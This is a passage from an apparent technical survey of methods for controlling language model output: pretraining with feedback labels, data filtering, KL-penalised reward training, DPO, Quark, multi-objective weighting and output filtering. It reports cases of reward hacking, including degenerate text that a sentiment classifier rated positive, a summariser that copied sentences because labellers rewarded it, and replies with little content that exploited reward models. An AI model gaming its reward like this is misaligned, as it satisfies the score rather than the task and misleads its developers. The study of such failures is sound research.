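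- For personal data, it was minus the number of names, email addresses and similar items per character, as counted by a detection program.
- For Python style, it was minus the number of violations of PEP 8, the language's style guide, per character.

They split each document x into segments x¹, x², and so on (sentences in prose, lines in code) and gave each segment a reward R(xⁱ). Standard pretraining maximises the objective L(x) = log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the document. The five alternatives each use a different L(x).

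Filtering counts a document only if its average reward is above a threshold t:

L(x) = log p(x) if the average of R(xⁱ) > t, and 0 otherwise

Korbak and colleagues discarded some documents and repeated the rest until the model had trained on the full number of tokens.

Conditional training keeps every document and puts a marker cⁱ before each segment, "good" if its reward reaches the threshold and "bad" if it doesn't:

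L(x) = log p(c¹, x¹, c², x², …)

Labelling each segment worked much better than putting one label on the whole document, as CTRL's developers had done with the source.

Unlikelihood training makes good segments more probable and the tokens in bad segments less probable. Here α sets the strength of the second part:

L(x) = Σ log p(xⁱ | earlier text) [over good segments] + α · Σ log(1 − p(token | earlier text)) [over tokens in bad segments]

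The penalty rises with the probability the model gives an unwanted token, from 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 to 2.3 at 0.9.

Reward-weighted regression trains on everything but gives better segments more weight:

L(x) = Σ log p(xⁱ | earlier text) · exp(R(xⁱ) / β)

The smaller β is, the more the reward affects a sentence's weight. With β = 1, a sentence with a 90% chance of being toxic has a weight of 0.41, compared with almost 1 for a harmless sentence. With β = 0.1, its weight falls to about 0.0001, so the method in effect filters out individual toxic sentences.

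Advantage-weighted regression also trains the model to predict each segment's reward. It calls this prediction V and gives more weight to segments that turn out better than predicted:

L(x) = α · Σ log p(token | earlier text) · exp((R(xⁱ) − V) / β) − (1 − α) · Σ (V − R(xⁱ))²

Both sums run over all tokens, and the second one trains the prediction itself.

#### What the comparison found

To measure toxicity, Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 texts from each model, with no prompt except the "good" marker for models that had learned one. Average toxicity was 0.0141 with standard training and 0.0011 with conditional training, about a thirteenth as high. Filtering was competitive with conditional training and produced fewer Python style violations. The two weighting methods improved only slightly on standard training. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but did little on the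 other two tasks.

They also had another language model search for prompts that would provoke unwanted output, building on its most successful attempts over ten rounds. Conditional training and filtering resisted these attacks well overall, although unlikelihood training was the most robust on toxicity. The attacks grew steadily more effective against every method and showed no sign of levelling off by the tenth round.

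Conditional training had little effect on general ability. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models trained on labelled text did slightly better than standard ones. The evidence on filtering conflicts. Korbak and colleagues measured each model's KL divergence from a much larger OpenAI model, GPT-3 for prose and Codex for code, and the filtered models had the highest divergence on personal data and Python style. Yet on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, filtering was the only one of the five methods to match standard training when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Korbak and colleagues point out that the divergence measure is biased towards models trained like GPT-3. It counts any difference from the larger model, including tidier code, so HumanEval is probably the better guide to programming ability.

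Detoxify both labelled the training text and scored the output, so the toxicity figures have the weakness described earlier of grading a method with its own classifier. This probably inflates the results only modestly, since the model imitates text that people wrote and doesn't search for outputs that score well. But any kind of insult that Detoxify misses would have been labelled "good" in training and missed again in the test.

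#### Labels from the start or added later

Korbak and colleagues also trained models in the standard way on the first half or nine-tenths of the data and used labels only for the rest, keeping the text and its order the same. On the personal-data task, the model trained with labels from the start produced about 1.3 items of personal data per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 for the model with labels on the second half and 2.3 for the one with labels on roughly the last tenth. An attacker needed ten rounds to get the fully labelled model to the level that the late-labelled one reached after one.

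Korbak and colleagues' explanation is that a model first trained without labels learns to produce unwanted text and then has to unlearn the habit, which large models do slowly. But the three models also received different amounts of labelled text, and if only that amount mattered, the ranking would be the same. Korbak and colleagues also say that the result is closely tied to the amount of feedback in training. Separating the two explanations would require putting the same number of labels at the start of one run and at the end of another.

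The distinction matters because adding labels during a long fine-tuning stage takes less compute than pretraining again from scratch. Korbak and colleagues note that even their shorter labelled stage used a tenth of the data, whereas fine-tuning at the time typically used less than 2% as much text as pretraining. Under either explanation, brief fine-tuning with labels should give weaker control than labelling from the start.

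### Does a model have to see what it should avoid?

Korbak and colleagues argue that unwanted text should stay in the training data. To avoid an insult when a prompt invites one, a model has to distinguish insults from other remarks, and it learns to do so from examples that filtering removes. A filtered model may rarely insult anyone unprompted, but it will be worse at recognising insults, and later training will have less of that ability to build on. The argument holds only if filtering can't remove the ability to write insults, since a model without that ability has nothing to avoid. Recent experiments on whether filtering can remove such abilities give different answers for different attributes.

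Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the argument on toxicity. They trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on the same clean web text, plus a share of posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for offensive content, that increased from one model to the next. Then they tried to make each model less toxic. The table shows toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for one of their two sets of prompts.

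| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of internal activations | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering of internal activations | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan model was the more toxic of the two before treatment but the less toxic after every treatment, though supervised fine-tuning made little difference to either. Weak steering provides the best evidence of a benefit, because it left the two models almost equally good at predicting ordinary text. The score of 2.6 for strong steering came with markedly worse prediction. Adding more than about 10% to 15% of 4chan text made the treated models more toxic again.

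Li and colleagues explain the result by the way a model stores concepts. A concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal activations. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. They measure the overlap of concept i by

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the concept's direction, as a vector of length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them or points exactly the opposite way. In a toy model, patterns that were rare in training overlapped more with the others, and the overlap shrank as examples were added. If toxicity behaves the same way, steering a clean-trained model away from it also disturbs unrelated concepts. In the real models the evidence was more modest. Simple classifiers that read the activations recognised toxic text about one percentage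 point more accurately on average in the model with the most 4chan text, although that model also had more components that were especially good at it.

Including some toxic text in the training data seems to help if the developer plans to steer the model or train it on preferences, but it does harm if the model is released straight after pretraining.

#### Rewriting harmful text

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering, rewriting and labelling on models with 1.7 billion parameters. Every model received some safety training after pretraining and was then fine-tuned on school maths problems. Harmless fine-tuning like this tends to weaken safety training. The researchers then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

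A model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with harmful requests 38.8% of the time, and one pretrained only on the safest documents did so 43.8% of the time. Maini and colleagues then added moderately unsafe text, rewritten to explain its dangers or the history behind it, which reduced the rate to 33.6%. In one example, a caption to a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request reduced the rate to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons based on the same material reduced it to 20.0%.

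The first comparison supports Korbak and colleagues, because the model with the least exposure to harmful text did worst. The later ones support only a weaker claim, that a model may need to learn about unwanted text but can apparently get much of that knowledge from descriptions. Rewritten text and refusals teach a model about harmful requests without giving it the original material to imitate.

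Maini and colleagues also kept unsafe text in its original wording but inserted a warning tag at 5% of positions. The tag never appeared in safe text. During generation, a program can compare several possible continuations, discard the half after which the tag is most likely, and choose among the rest by ordinary probability. The compliance rate was about 8% with tags in pretraining, compared with about 30% with standard pretraining and tags only in the later instruction tuning.

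The 8% appears to be the result for the complete recipe, including the rewritten text. If so, early tags lowered the rate from 20% to 8% and late tags from 39% to 30%, so early tags still did better, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

### Removing a capability and shaping a style

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering training data can make a model easier to control. They wanted models that knew as little medicine as possible but still knew biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. They used a classifier to find medical words and phrases within documents, rather than dropping whole documents. In the most effective version, they replaced each of these tokens with a blank marker and left the marker out of the training objective.

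For Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical tokens from the training data reduced performance on medical text as much as training with 7,000 times less computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about 30 times less. Medical passages often occur in documents about other subjects, and models can learn from these fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, trained on English documents, picked up some French from phrases quoted in them. After token filtering, their models scored close to chance on medical exam questions, and one answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Scores outside biology and medicine didn't drop noticeably.

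Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests. The models trained with medical tokens removed refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. This contradicts the argument for keeping unwanted text, which implies that filtered models would do badly at this task. Models trained with whole documents removed did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

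This seems to contradict the results on toxicity, but Rathi and Radford explain the difference convincingly. A model that has never trained on medical terms can recognise a health question by its unfamiliar words. This doesn't work for insults, which consist largely of words that also appear in harmless text. In the earlier example of a man who "grabbed" a woman after she rejected his advance, no filter could sensibly remove "grabbed" and "her" from the training data. The filtered models also had trouble telling neurology from infectious diseases, as one would expect if all medicine was equally unfamiliar to them.

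Filtering suits a capability that depends on specific knowledge, especially if people will try to restore it. Fine-tuning the largest model on medical text took 13 times as many tokens to restore normal performance when tokens had been removed from its training data as when a leading method had erased the knowledge after training. Labelling doesn't offer this protection, because the model still learns the knowledge under the other label. Toxicity, formality and politeness are closer to styles. For these, labels or explanations work better than leaving text out, because a model needs the same vocabulary for both sides of the contrast.

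When developers label or select text by quality, they want to increase an ability rather than suppress something. Cui and colleagues trained models on documents with the highest of five grades in a maths collection, then on the top two and top three grades. Adding the weaker documents improved results with the same amount of computing. The model trained only on the top grade eventually got worse, probably because it kept repeating a small set of texts. Every version had quality labels, so the experiment shows the benefit of keeping weaker text but not of labelling it. Mohri and colleagues found a similar benefit from keeping weaker text without labels.

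### What else a label brings with it

A model learns to associate a label with every regular difference between the texts that have it and those that don't. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the source website before each training document. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address then made the output less toxic, while 4chan's address lowered scores on question-answering tests unrelated to politeness. On one test of common sense, the model scored 53.6% with the 4chan address and 60.9% with that of a trivia website.

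The method also made training more efficient. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average test score of a standard model trained on 50% more text. The gain was the same when Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, so a label's wording doesn't matter for training as long as the label groups similar documents. Readable labels have an advantage during generation because users can make up new ones. Several invented addresses, including factquizmaster.com, improved test results.

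Labels for quality can also have unexpected effects. In one of Cui and colleagues' programming tests, the model had to write a function with a specified name, such as "find_Volume". With the label "high", it often used a more descriptive name instead, such as "calculate_triangular_prism_volume". The checking program couldn't find the function, so the score fell from 49.6% without a label to 21.8%. Presumably, highly graded code in the training data tended to have longer names.

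When Cui and colleagues supplied the first line of the function, the score rose to 59.4% after "high" and 61.5% after "low", against 52.1% without a label. In this version of the model, only documents from selected maths and code collections had labels, so any label indicated text from those collections. On this test, the quality labels seem to have worked mainly as source labels, much like those of CTRL.

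Models also learn the errors in their labels. Suppose 5% of the sentences in a collection are rude, and a classifier catches four-fifths of these while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. About 1.1% of the sentences labelled "polite" are then rude. A model that imitates those sentences perfectly will be rude at the same rate, but the same classifier would give it a perfect score. If many of the wrongly flagged sentences mention a particular minority, the model also learns that polite text seldom mentions that minority. Deleting the flagged sentences instead of labelling them has much the same effect. Korbak and colleagues cite Welbl and colleagues' work on filtered training sets as evidence that filtering can amplify social biases.

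Lowering the threshold for flagging text means the classifier misses less unwanted text but flags more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can make an effective filter if it flags text generously and the developer has enough computing power. Generous flagging also removes some biology text when the target is medicine, and it may produce a model that avoids harmless subjects when the aim is politeness.

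Finally, someone has to choose the attributes and label the text before training starts. A program can label length exactly, and a web page usually comes with its source, but sarcasm is harder to label, and if a set of biographies is lopsided, there may be nothing in any single biography to label. Labels can also make a model dependent on them. When Gao and colleagues put a web address before every document, the average test score without an address dropped from 55.7% to 50.3%. They fixed this by leaving out the addresses for the last tenth of training. A developer who later wants an attribute that nobody labelled will usually fine-tune the existing model, either on new labelled examples or with a reward for the attribute, because a new pretraining run is rarely worth the cost.

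## Training a model to score well on an attribute

Labelling requires a collection of text that already contains the attribute. Training with a reward requires only a way to score what the model writes, which helps when people can recognise an attribute but can't easily find examples of it. The training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes replies to a batch of prompts.
2. A scorer gives each reply a number. The scorer can be an attribute classifier, a counting program or a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which replies people prefer.
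3. The training program subtracts a penalty that grows with how much more probable the reply has become than it was under the base model.
4. The program adjusts the model to make replies with high net scores more probable and replies with low ones less probable.

If q is the model in training and p the base model, the loop searches for the q that maximises

J(q) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(q‖p)

Here E[r(x)] is the average reward of the texts that q generates, and β is the penalty per unit of divergence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used this objective in an OpenAI experiment whose approach later work followed.

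### The best possible model under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution. Writing out the averages gives

J(q) = Σ q(x) · [r(x) − β log(q(x) / p(x))]

Now define a distribution q* by

q*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all texts, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r(x) = β log(q*(x)/p(x)) + β log Z. After substitution into J(q), the base model cancels out:

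J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q‖q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the best possible model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof to simulate reward training for agents built on models that outsiders can't retrain.

Suppose a model can answer a customer in three ways, with warmth scores of 0, 1 and 2. The table gives rounded figures for the best model at different values of β.

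| | Curt reply (0) | Friendly reply (1) | Very warm reply (2) | Average warmth | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.30 |

For β = 1, the three products p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) are 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 1.98, gives the probabilities in the table. Each extra point of warmth multiplies a reply's weight by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 7.4 at β = 0.5. At β = 1, a model that always gave the very warm reply would score 2 − 2.30 = −0.30 on the full objective, below the untrained model's 0.40.

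The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model so that its scores for the base model's texts had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

### When a reward amounts to conditioning

If the reward is the logarithm of the attribute probability, r(x) = log p(a | x), and β is 1, then exp(r(x)/β) is simply p(a | x). The optimum becomes

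q*(x) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

which is the ideal controlled distribution p(x | a). With β = 0.5 the attribute probability enters squared, as if two independent readers both had to call the text positive. In the soup example, this raises the share of positive sentences from 78% to 87% and lowers the probability of "cold" from 8% to 1%.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that reward training in general is best understood as conditioning the base model on evidence, with the reward as that evidence. Filtering can have the same target. If the reward is zero for clean texts and minus infinity for texts with a curse word, the optimum is exactly the distribution that a filter produces by discarding every draft that contains one. Choosing a target is therefore a separate problem from finding a way to reach it.

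Whether training matches conditioning depends on the form of the score. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier's log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of its log probability. Conditioning gives almost the same weight to a text that is 99% likely to be positive as to one that is 99.9% likely. With log odds and β = 1, the 99.9% text gets about ten times the weight, so training keeps pushing towards the most extreme scores.

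### What happens without the penalty

Without the penalty, the best model always writes the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley stress that this would happen even with a perfect scorer, because the model gains nothing under the objective by also producing other good answers. The loss of variety is therefore a separate problem from errors in the reward, although the two often occur together.

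When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty for drifting from the base model, it continued a declaration of love, a quarrel about a dress and a conversation about a plane crash with the same words, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly". The sentiment classifier rated this output 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for randomness produced more varied gibberish with the same score. The penalty keeps the output close to ordinary language. Ziegler and colleagues made this part of the task. They asked people to judge only the style and relied on the base model for coherence and relevance.

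### Learning sentiment from 5,000 choices

For their main sentiment test, Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Given a 32-to-64-token excerpt from a book, the model generated the next 24 tokens. Paid labellers saw four continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one. The researchers trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices, then ran the loop for two million continuations, adjusting β to reach a KL divergence of 10. By the formula for yes-or-no constraints, a filter whose output had the same KL divergence would accept about one draft in 22,000.

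On 1,024 new excerpts, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. A second model, trained to be "vividly descriptive", was preferred in 86% of its comparisons. Training on 20,000 labeller choices instead of 5,000 made no clear difference. OpenAI's summary notes that the same labellers made the training choices and judged the results, so the result shows that the model learned their taste. Tastes also differed between people. Two of the researchers choosing from the same four sentiment continuations agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices.

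Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model on the scores of a classifier that had learned sentiment from Amazon reviews. In 77% of comparisons, labellers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one. The samples suggest that this was because the classifier-trained model's text, though also positive, read like a product review. In a story about a character called Gunnar, it continued with "I love this. I love this whole room." The model trained on human choices wrote "Gunnar smiled at Ailia and waited for her to smile back."

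### A test of how well training reaches the optimum

Most early experiments used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to adjust the model. It needs a separate reward model and fresh samples throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to aim for the same optimum without either. Rearranging the formula for q* gives the difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt:

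r(x₁) − r(x₂) = β log(q*(x₁)/p(x₁)) − β log(q*(x₂)/p(x₂))

The term with Z is the same for both replies, so it cancels. In the warmth example at β = 1, the log ratio is log(0.373/0.1) = 1.32 for the very warm reply and log(0.353/0.7) = −0.68 for the curt one. The difference is 2, which equals the gap between their warmth scores. The method, DPO for short, takes pairs of replies with one marked as better and adjusts the model's probabilities until the differences they imply fit the markings.

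To test DPO on sentiment, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on film reviews and had it complete other reviews from their openings. A sentiment classifier picked the better completion in each pair and also provided the true reward. They trained 22 models with different methods and settings, then plotted average reward against KL divergence. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

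Since DPO and PPO have the same theoretical optimum, the gap shows how far PPO fell short of it. Ziegler and colleagues had seen a similar shortfall after two million continuations, though longer training closed most of it. Training and grading with the same classifier is fair here, because the question was how efficiently each method raises a given score. The test doesn't show whether readers found the reviews more positive.

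### Reward levels as control codes

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) combines rewards with the control codes of conditional training. It ranks the model's continuations by reward and divides them into five equal groups, each with its own code. It then trains the model to predict each continuation from its group's code, with a KL penalty. In the next round, the model writes with the code for the highest-reward group, which adds better texts to the collection. Users also generate text with that code.

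The sentiment test used GPT-2 Large, with a reward from a sentiment classifier. The table gives the share of continuations that the same classifier scored as positive. After the negative openings, none of plain GPT-2's continuations were scored as positive.

| Method | Positive after negative openings | Positive after neutral openings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no control | 0% | 50.0% | 11.4 |
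| DExperts (steering) | 36.4% | 94.5% | 25.8 |
| PPO | 43.1% | 94.1% | 15.2 |
| Quark | 46.6% | 95.0% | 14.5 |

Quark and PPO were trained with the same classifier that graded them, and DExperts was not, so some of their lead may be an artefact. Human judges also favoured Quark, but less clearly. They rated its text more positive than DExperts' in 32% of pairs and less positive in 18%. Against PPO, the figures were 16% and 6%. Both trained models also had lower perplexity, which is probably the more important difference from steering. In the toxicity tests, where the reward came from Google's Perspective API, Quark reduced the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 from 52% to 3.5%, and PPO reduced it to 4.4%.

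Training on texts with low rewards as well helped keep the output varied and fluent. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the best fifth, the chance of a toxic text fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, but the share of distinct word pairs dropped from 79% to 43% and perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9. Removing the KL penalty hardly changed anything. Quark is less prone to collapse than directly maximising a reward because it imitates texts that the model has already written, including mediocre ones.

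### Several attributes at once

A developer who wants warm, accurate and short replies can combine the scores for these attributes using fixed weights, r(x) = w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + …, and train as before. Training fixes the trade-off between the attributes in the model, so a user who wants less warmth needs a different model.

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lets the user set the level of each attribute at generation, with settings that work much like control codes. The researchers, at NVIDIA, trained a model to rate replies from 0 to 9 on seven attributes, including quality, humour and toxicity. They used its ratings to label a large set of conversations, then fine-tuned a 43-billion-parameter model to write each reply given the prompt and the ratings. Finally, they had this model write replies at the highest quality setting, rated them and fine-tuned the model again on the rated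 replies.

At low humour settings, the model answered a question about a good way to spend a day with a list of activities. At level 6 it added a reminder to brush your teeth and go to bed at a reasonable hour, and at level 9 it gave a joke instead of advice: "By spending it with you, of course!" When asked for a joke at level 6 or below, it replied that it didn't know any.

The toxicity setting had a weaker effect. On 100 provocative prompts, average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.063 at level 0 to 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104 at levels 3, 6 and 9, so even the highest setting was far from the top of the scale. According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), a likely cause is that the original training doesn't enforce the requested levels in what the model generates. Its revised method compares several sampled replies and uses the conditioning formula again, training the model towards the distribution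 that Bayes' rule gives for the requested levels.

A weight sets how much of one attribute the model should give up for another, and its meaning depends on the scales of both scores. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) raises the question of what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means, which has no answer until those scales are fixed. A requested level, such as "positive", is easier to understand, but it needs a reward that peaks at that level, because a reward that simply rises with positivity will never favour "positive" over "very positive". *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) uses a reward that peaks at the requested level, checking the intensity of the whole sentence and of its individual words.

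Much recent work still uses weights, but lets the user set them. A developer can train one model per reward and combine the models later, either by averaging their parameters (Rewarded Soup) or by mixing their next-token probabilities (MOD). A developer can also train a single model that receives the weights as part of its input. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) takes this second approach and focuses on which weights to use in training, because the usual method of maximising the average result over many weights can hide poor results for some users.

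*MATO* (2026) compared several of these methods by moving the weight from helpfulness to humour in steps of 0.2. Trained methods, including MOD, shifted smoothly between the two. Writing the weights into a prompt gave strong results at some settings but poor control over the balance, perhaps because a single prompt doesn't convey relative importance well. But the trained methods were more likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward models with replies that had little content. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, moved user-set attributes back into pretraining, through a separate input that prompt text can't overwrite.

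Weighted sums can also rule out a balanced reply that some users would want. Suppose one reply scores 10 for humour and 0 for persuasion, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme replies always gets at least 5 and the balanced reply gets 4, so the balanced reply never wins. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes this limit and changes the weights during training instead of fixing them. Average scores can hide the problem, because a model that alternates between the two extremes averages 5 on each attribute without ever writing a reply that has both. This may partly explain why, as Labroo and colleagues describe, methods with smooth control of one attribute rarely extend to two.

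### How a scorer's mistakes become habits

The optimum multiplies each text's probability by an exponential of its score, so a rare text that the scorer overrates can make up most of the model's output. Suppose the warmth example has a fourth reply, a meaningless string of hearts that the base model writes once in 10,000 times, and the scorer wrongly gives it a 5. The string makes up 0.7% of the optimal model's replies at β = 1, 22% at β = 0.5 and more than 99% at β = 0.25. A filter that accepts every reply scoring at least 2 would also let the hearts through, but they would make up only one in a thousand accepted replies.

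Real examples are usually less extreme. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) set the humour weight to its maximum in a conversation about music classes for babies. One method filled its reply with emojis and remarks such as "Haha!", while another used casual slang about decades. Both replies scored close to 1.0 for humour, so the scorer gave no reason to prefer actual jokes to emojis and slang. These methods apply rewards while the model is writing, but training with the same scorer would make the model use emojis routinely.

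People make exploitable mistakes too. When Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human choices to train a model to summarise, it learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are quick to check. Copying had an advantage, since 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, but it wasn't the skill the researchers had wanted to teach.

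A programming error in the same project shows how much the result depends on the score. The error reversed the sign of the reward, but training still kept the output close to natural language, so the text remained fluent. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

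### Why variety shrinks

The training objective itself causes some loss of variety. At β = 0.5, the very warm reply makes up 71% of the optimal output, even if many customers would be just as happy with the friendly one. The scores measure how warm a reply is and don't account for how often customers have already seen it.

Training can also reduce variety more than the target requires. By its formula, J(q) is lower than J(q*) by β · KL(q‖q*). If a model writes only texts that make up half of q*'s probability, in the same relative proportions, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69. At β = 0.1, this lowers J(q) by only 0.07 points of reward, so slightly overrating the texts it still writes can outweigh the reduction. Training then has little chance to restore the missing texts, because it scores only what the current model writes. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*,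 treats reward training as one case of a broader family of methods that match a target distribution, some of which can also set targets for a whole collection of texts.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is a stronger penalty, which limits how far the model can follow a faulty score but doesn't correct the score. In the example with the hearts, raising β from 0.25 to 1 nearly eliminates them, but it also cuts the average warmth of the genuine replies from 1.96 to 1.02. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, compared with stopping early, an explicit penalty gave a higher measured reward at the same KL divergence but no improvement in the true reward.

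Developers can also change the score. If they cap it at 2, the hearts score no higher than a very warm reply and remain about as rare as they are in filtered output. Developers can also average the scores from several scorers. If a second scorer correctly gives the hearts 0 and agrees about the other replies, the average is 2.5, and at β = 0.5 the hearts drop from 22% of replies to 0.2%. Taking the lower of the two scores makes them even rarer. Neither averaging nor taking the lower score helps if both scorers make the same mistake.

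A reward model learns from the base model's texts, so its scores become less reliable as the trained model starts to write differently. The most direct remedy is to collect fresh labels. Ziegler and colleagues had people judge new samples throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. For sentiment and description this made no difference, presumably because the first 5,000 choices already covered what the model went on to write. For summaries, labellers preferred the resulting model in about two-thirds of comparisons with one trained on old labels alone. But continuous labelling made it harder to check the labellers' work, and the researchers failed to notice in time that the labellers were rewarding copying.

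## Filtering and steering the output of a trained model

A developer who has a way to score texts can apply it to a model's drafts instead of using it to train the model, where a faulty score would affect every answer. The simplest method is rejection sampling, in which the program draws a text from the base model, returns it if it passes a check, and draws again if it fails.

### Drawing until a text passes

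With a perfect checker, rejection sampling produces exactly the ideal controlled distribution. Suppose a share s of the base model's texts has the attribute. On any one draw, the program returns a particular acceptable text x with probability p(x), and it returns some acceptable text with probability s. A failed draw has no influence on the next one, so the probability of finally getting x is

p(x) / s = p(x | a)

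If readers disagree about an attribute, the program can accept each text with probability p(a | x). In the soup example, it accepts "good" nine times in ten and "cold" one time in ten. A single draw then returns "good" with probability 0.27 and "cold" with probability 0.04. Dividing these by 0.51, the total probability that a draw is accepted, gives the controlled probabilities of 0.53 and 0.08. Like conditional training, this method does not require estimating how an unfinished sentence will end.

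*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) uses a theorem about systems whose output always has the attribute. The KL divergence of such a system from the base model equals −log s plus the system's divergence from the filtered distribution. The first term is the filtered distribution's own divergence from the base model, which no such system can avoid. In the strict soup example, always writing "good" has a divergence of 1.204, of which 0.916 comes from the constraint and 0.288 from an unnecessary preference for "good" over "superb".

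Developers can also filter the output of a model already trained for the attribute. If training raises the share of acceptable outputs from 1% to 20%, the average number of draws needed to get one falls from 100 to 5, and the filter removes the remaining failures. But if training has also made the model favour "good" over "superb" more than before, the filter does not correct that imbalance.

If each draft has probability s of being acceptable, a service must generate 1/s drafts on average to get one that is. But it can't keep a user waiting indefinitely, and if it stops after n drafts, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − s)ⁿ. With s = 0.2 and four drafts, that is 0.8⁴, or 41%. To be 99% sure of an acceptable text, the service needs 21 drafts at s = 0.2 and 459 at s = 0.01. Generating them in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

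In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of wasted drafts by recording every opening that has proved impossible to finish correctly. Later draws avoid these openings, so a larger share of drafts is accepted, and the accepted texts still follow the exact constrained distribution. They tested the method on tasks such as generating molecules and inputs for testing programs, where an early error can make a valid result impossible. The method would help less with politeness, because almost any text that opens rudely can still be made acceptable, for example by adding an apology.

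### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose a checker passes 95% of the texts that have the attribute and 5% of those that don't. If 200 of 1,000 drafts have the attribute, it passes 190 of them and 40 of the other 800, so 17% of the texts that pass lack the attribute. If only 10 of 1,000 drafts have it, the checker passes an average of 9.5 of them and 49.5 of the others, so 84% of the texts that pass lack it. Someone who only counts drafts would miss this problem, because the program finds a passing text after about 17 drafts on average but needs about 105 to find one that passes and has the attribute.

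A second checker with the same error rates would reduce the 84% to 22%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's.

An output filter is better at removing a rare fault than at finding texts with a rare desired quality. If 3% of drafts are toxic, a checker with the same error rates reduces the toxic share of what users see to about 0.16%, although 63% of the drafts it rejects are harmless.

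### Keeping the best of several drafts

Some scores have no natural threshold for accepting a draft. Best-of-n selection doesn't need one, because the program always generates n drafts and returns the one with the highest score.

The effect on the model's distribution has a simple formula if no two drafts tie. Let u be the share of the base model's texts that score below x. A draft of x wins if the other n − 1 drafts all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Since any of the n drafts could be x, the new distribution is

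q(x) = n · uⁿ⁻¹ · p(x)

The KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) · log u over the winning drafts. For these, u behaves like the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that number averages −1/n. This gives

KL(q‖p) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is smaller when there are ties, so the formula is an upper bound. It gives 0.64 for four drafts, 1.84 for sixteen and 3.62 for a hundred.

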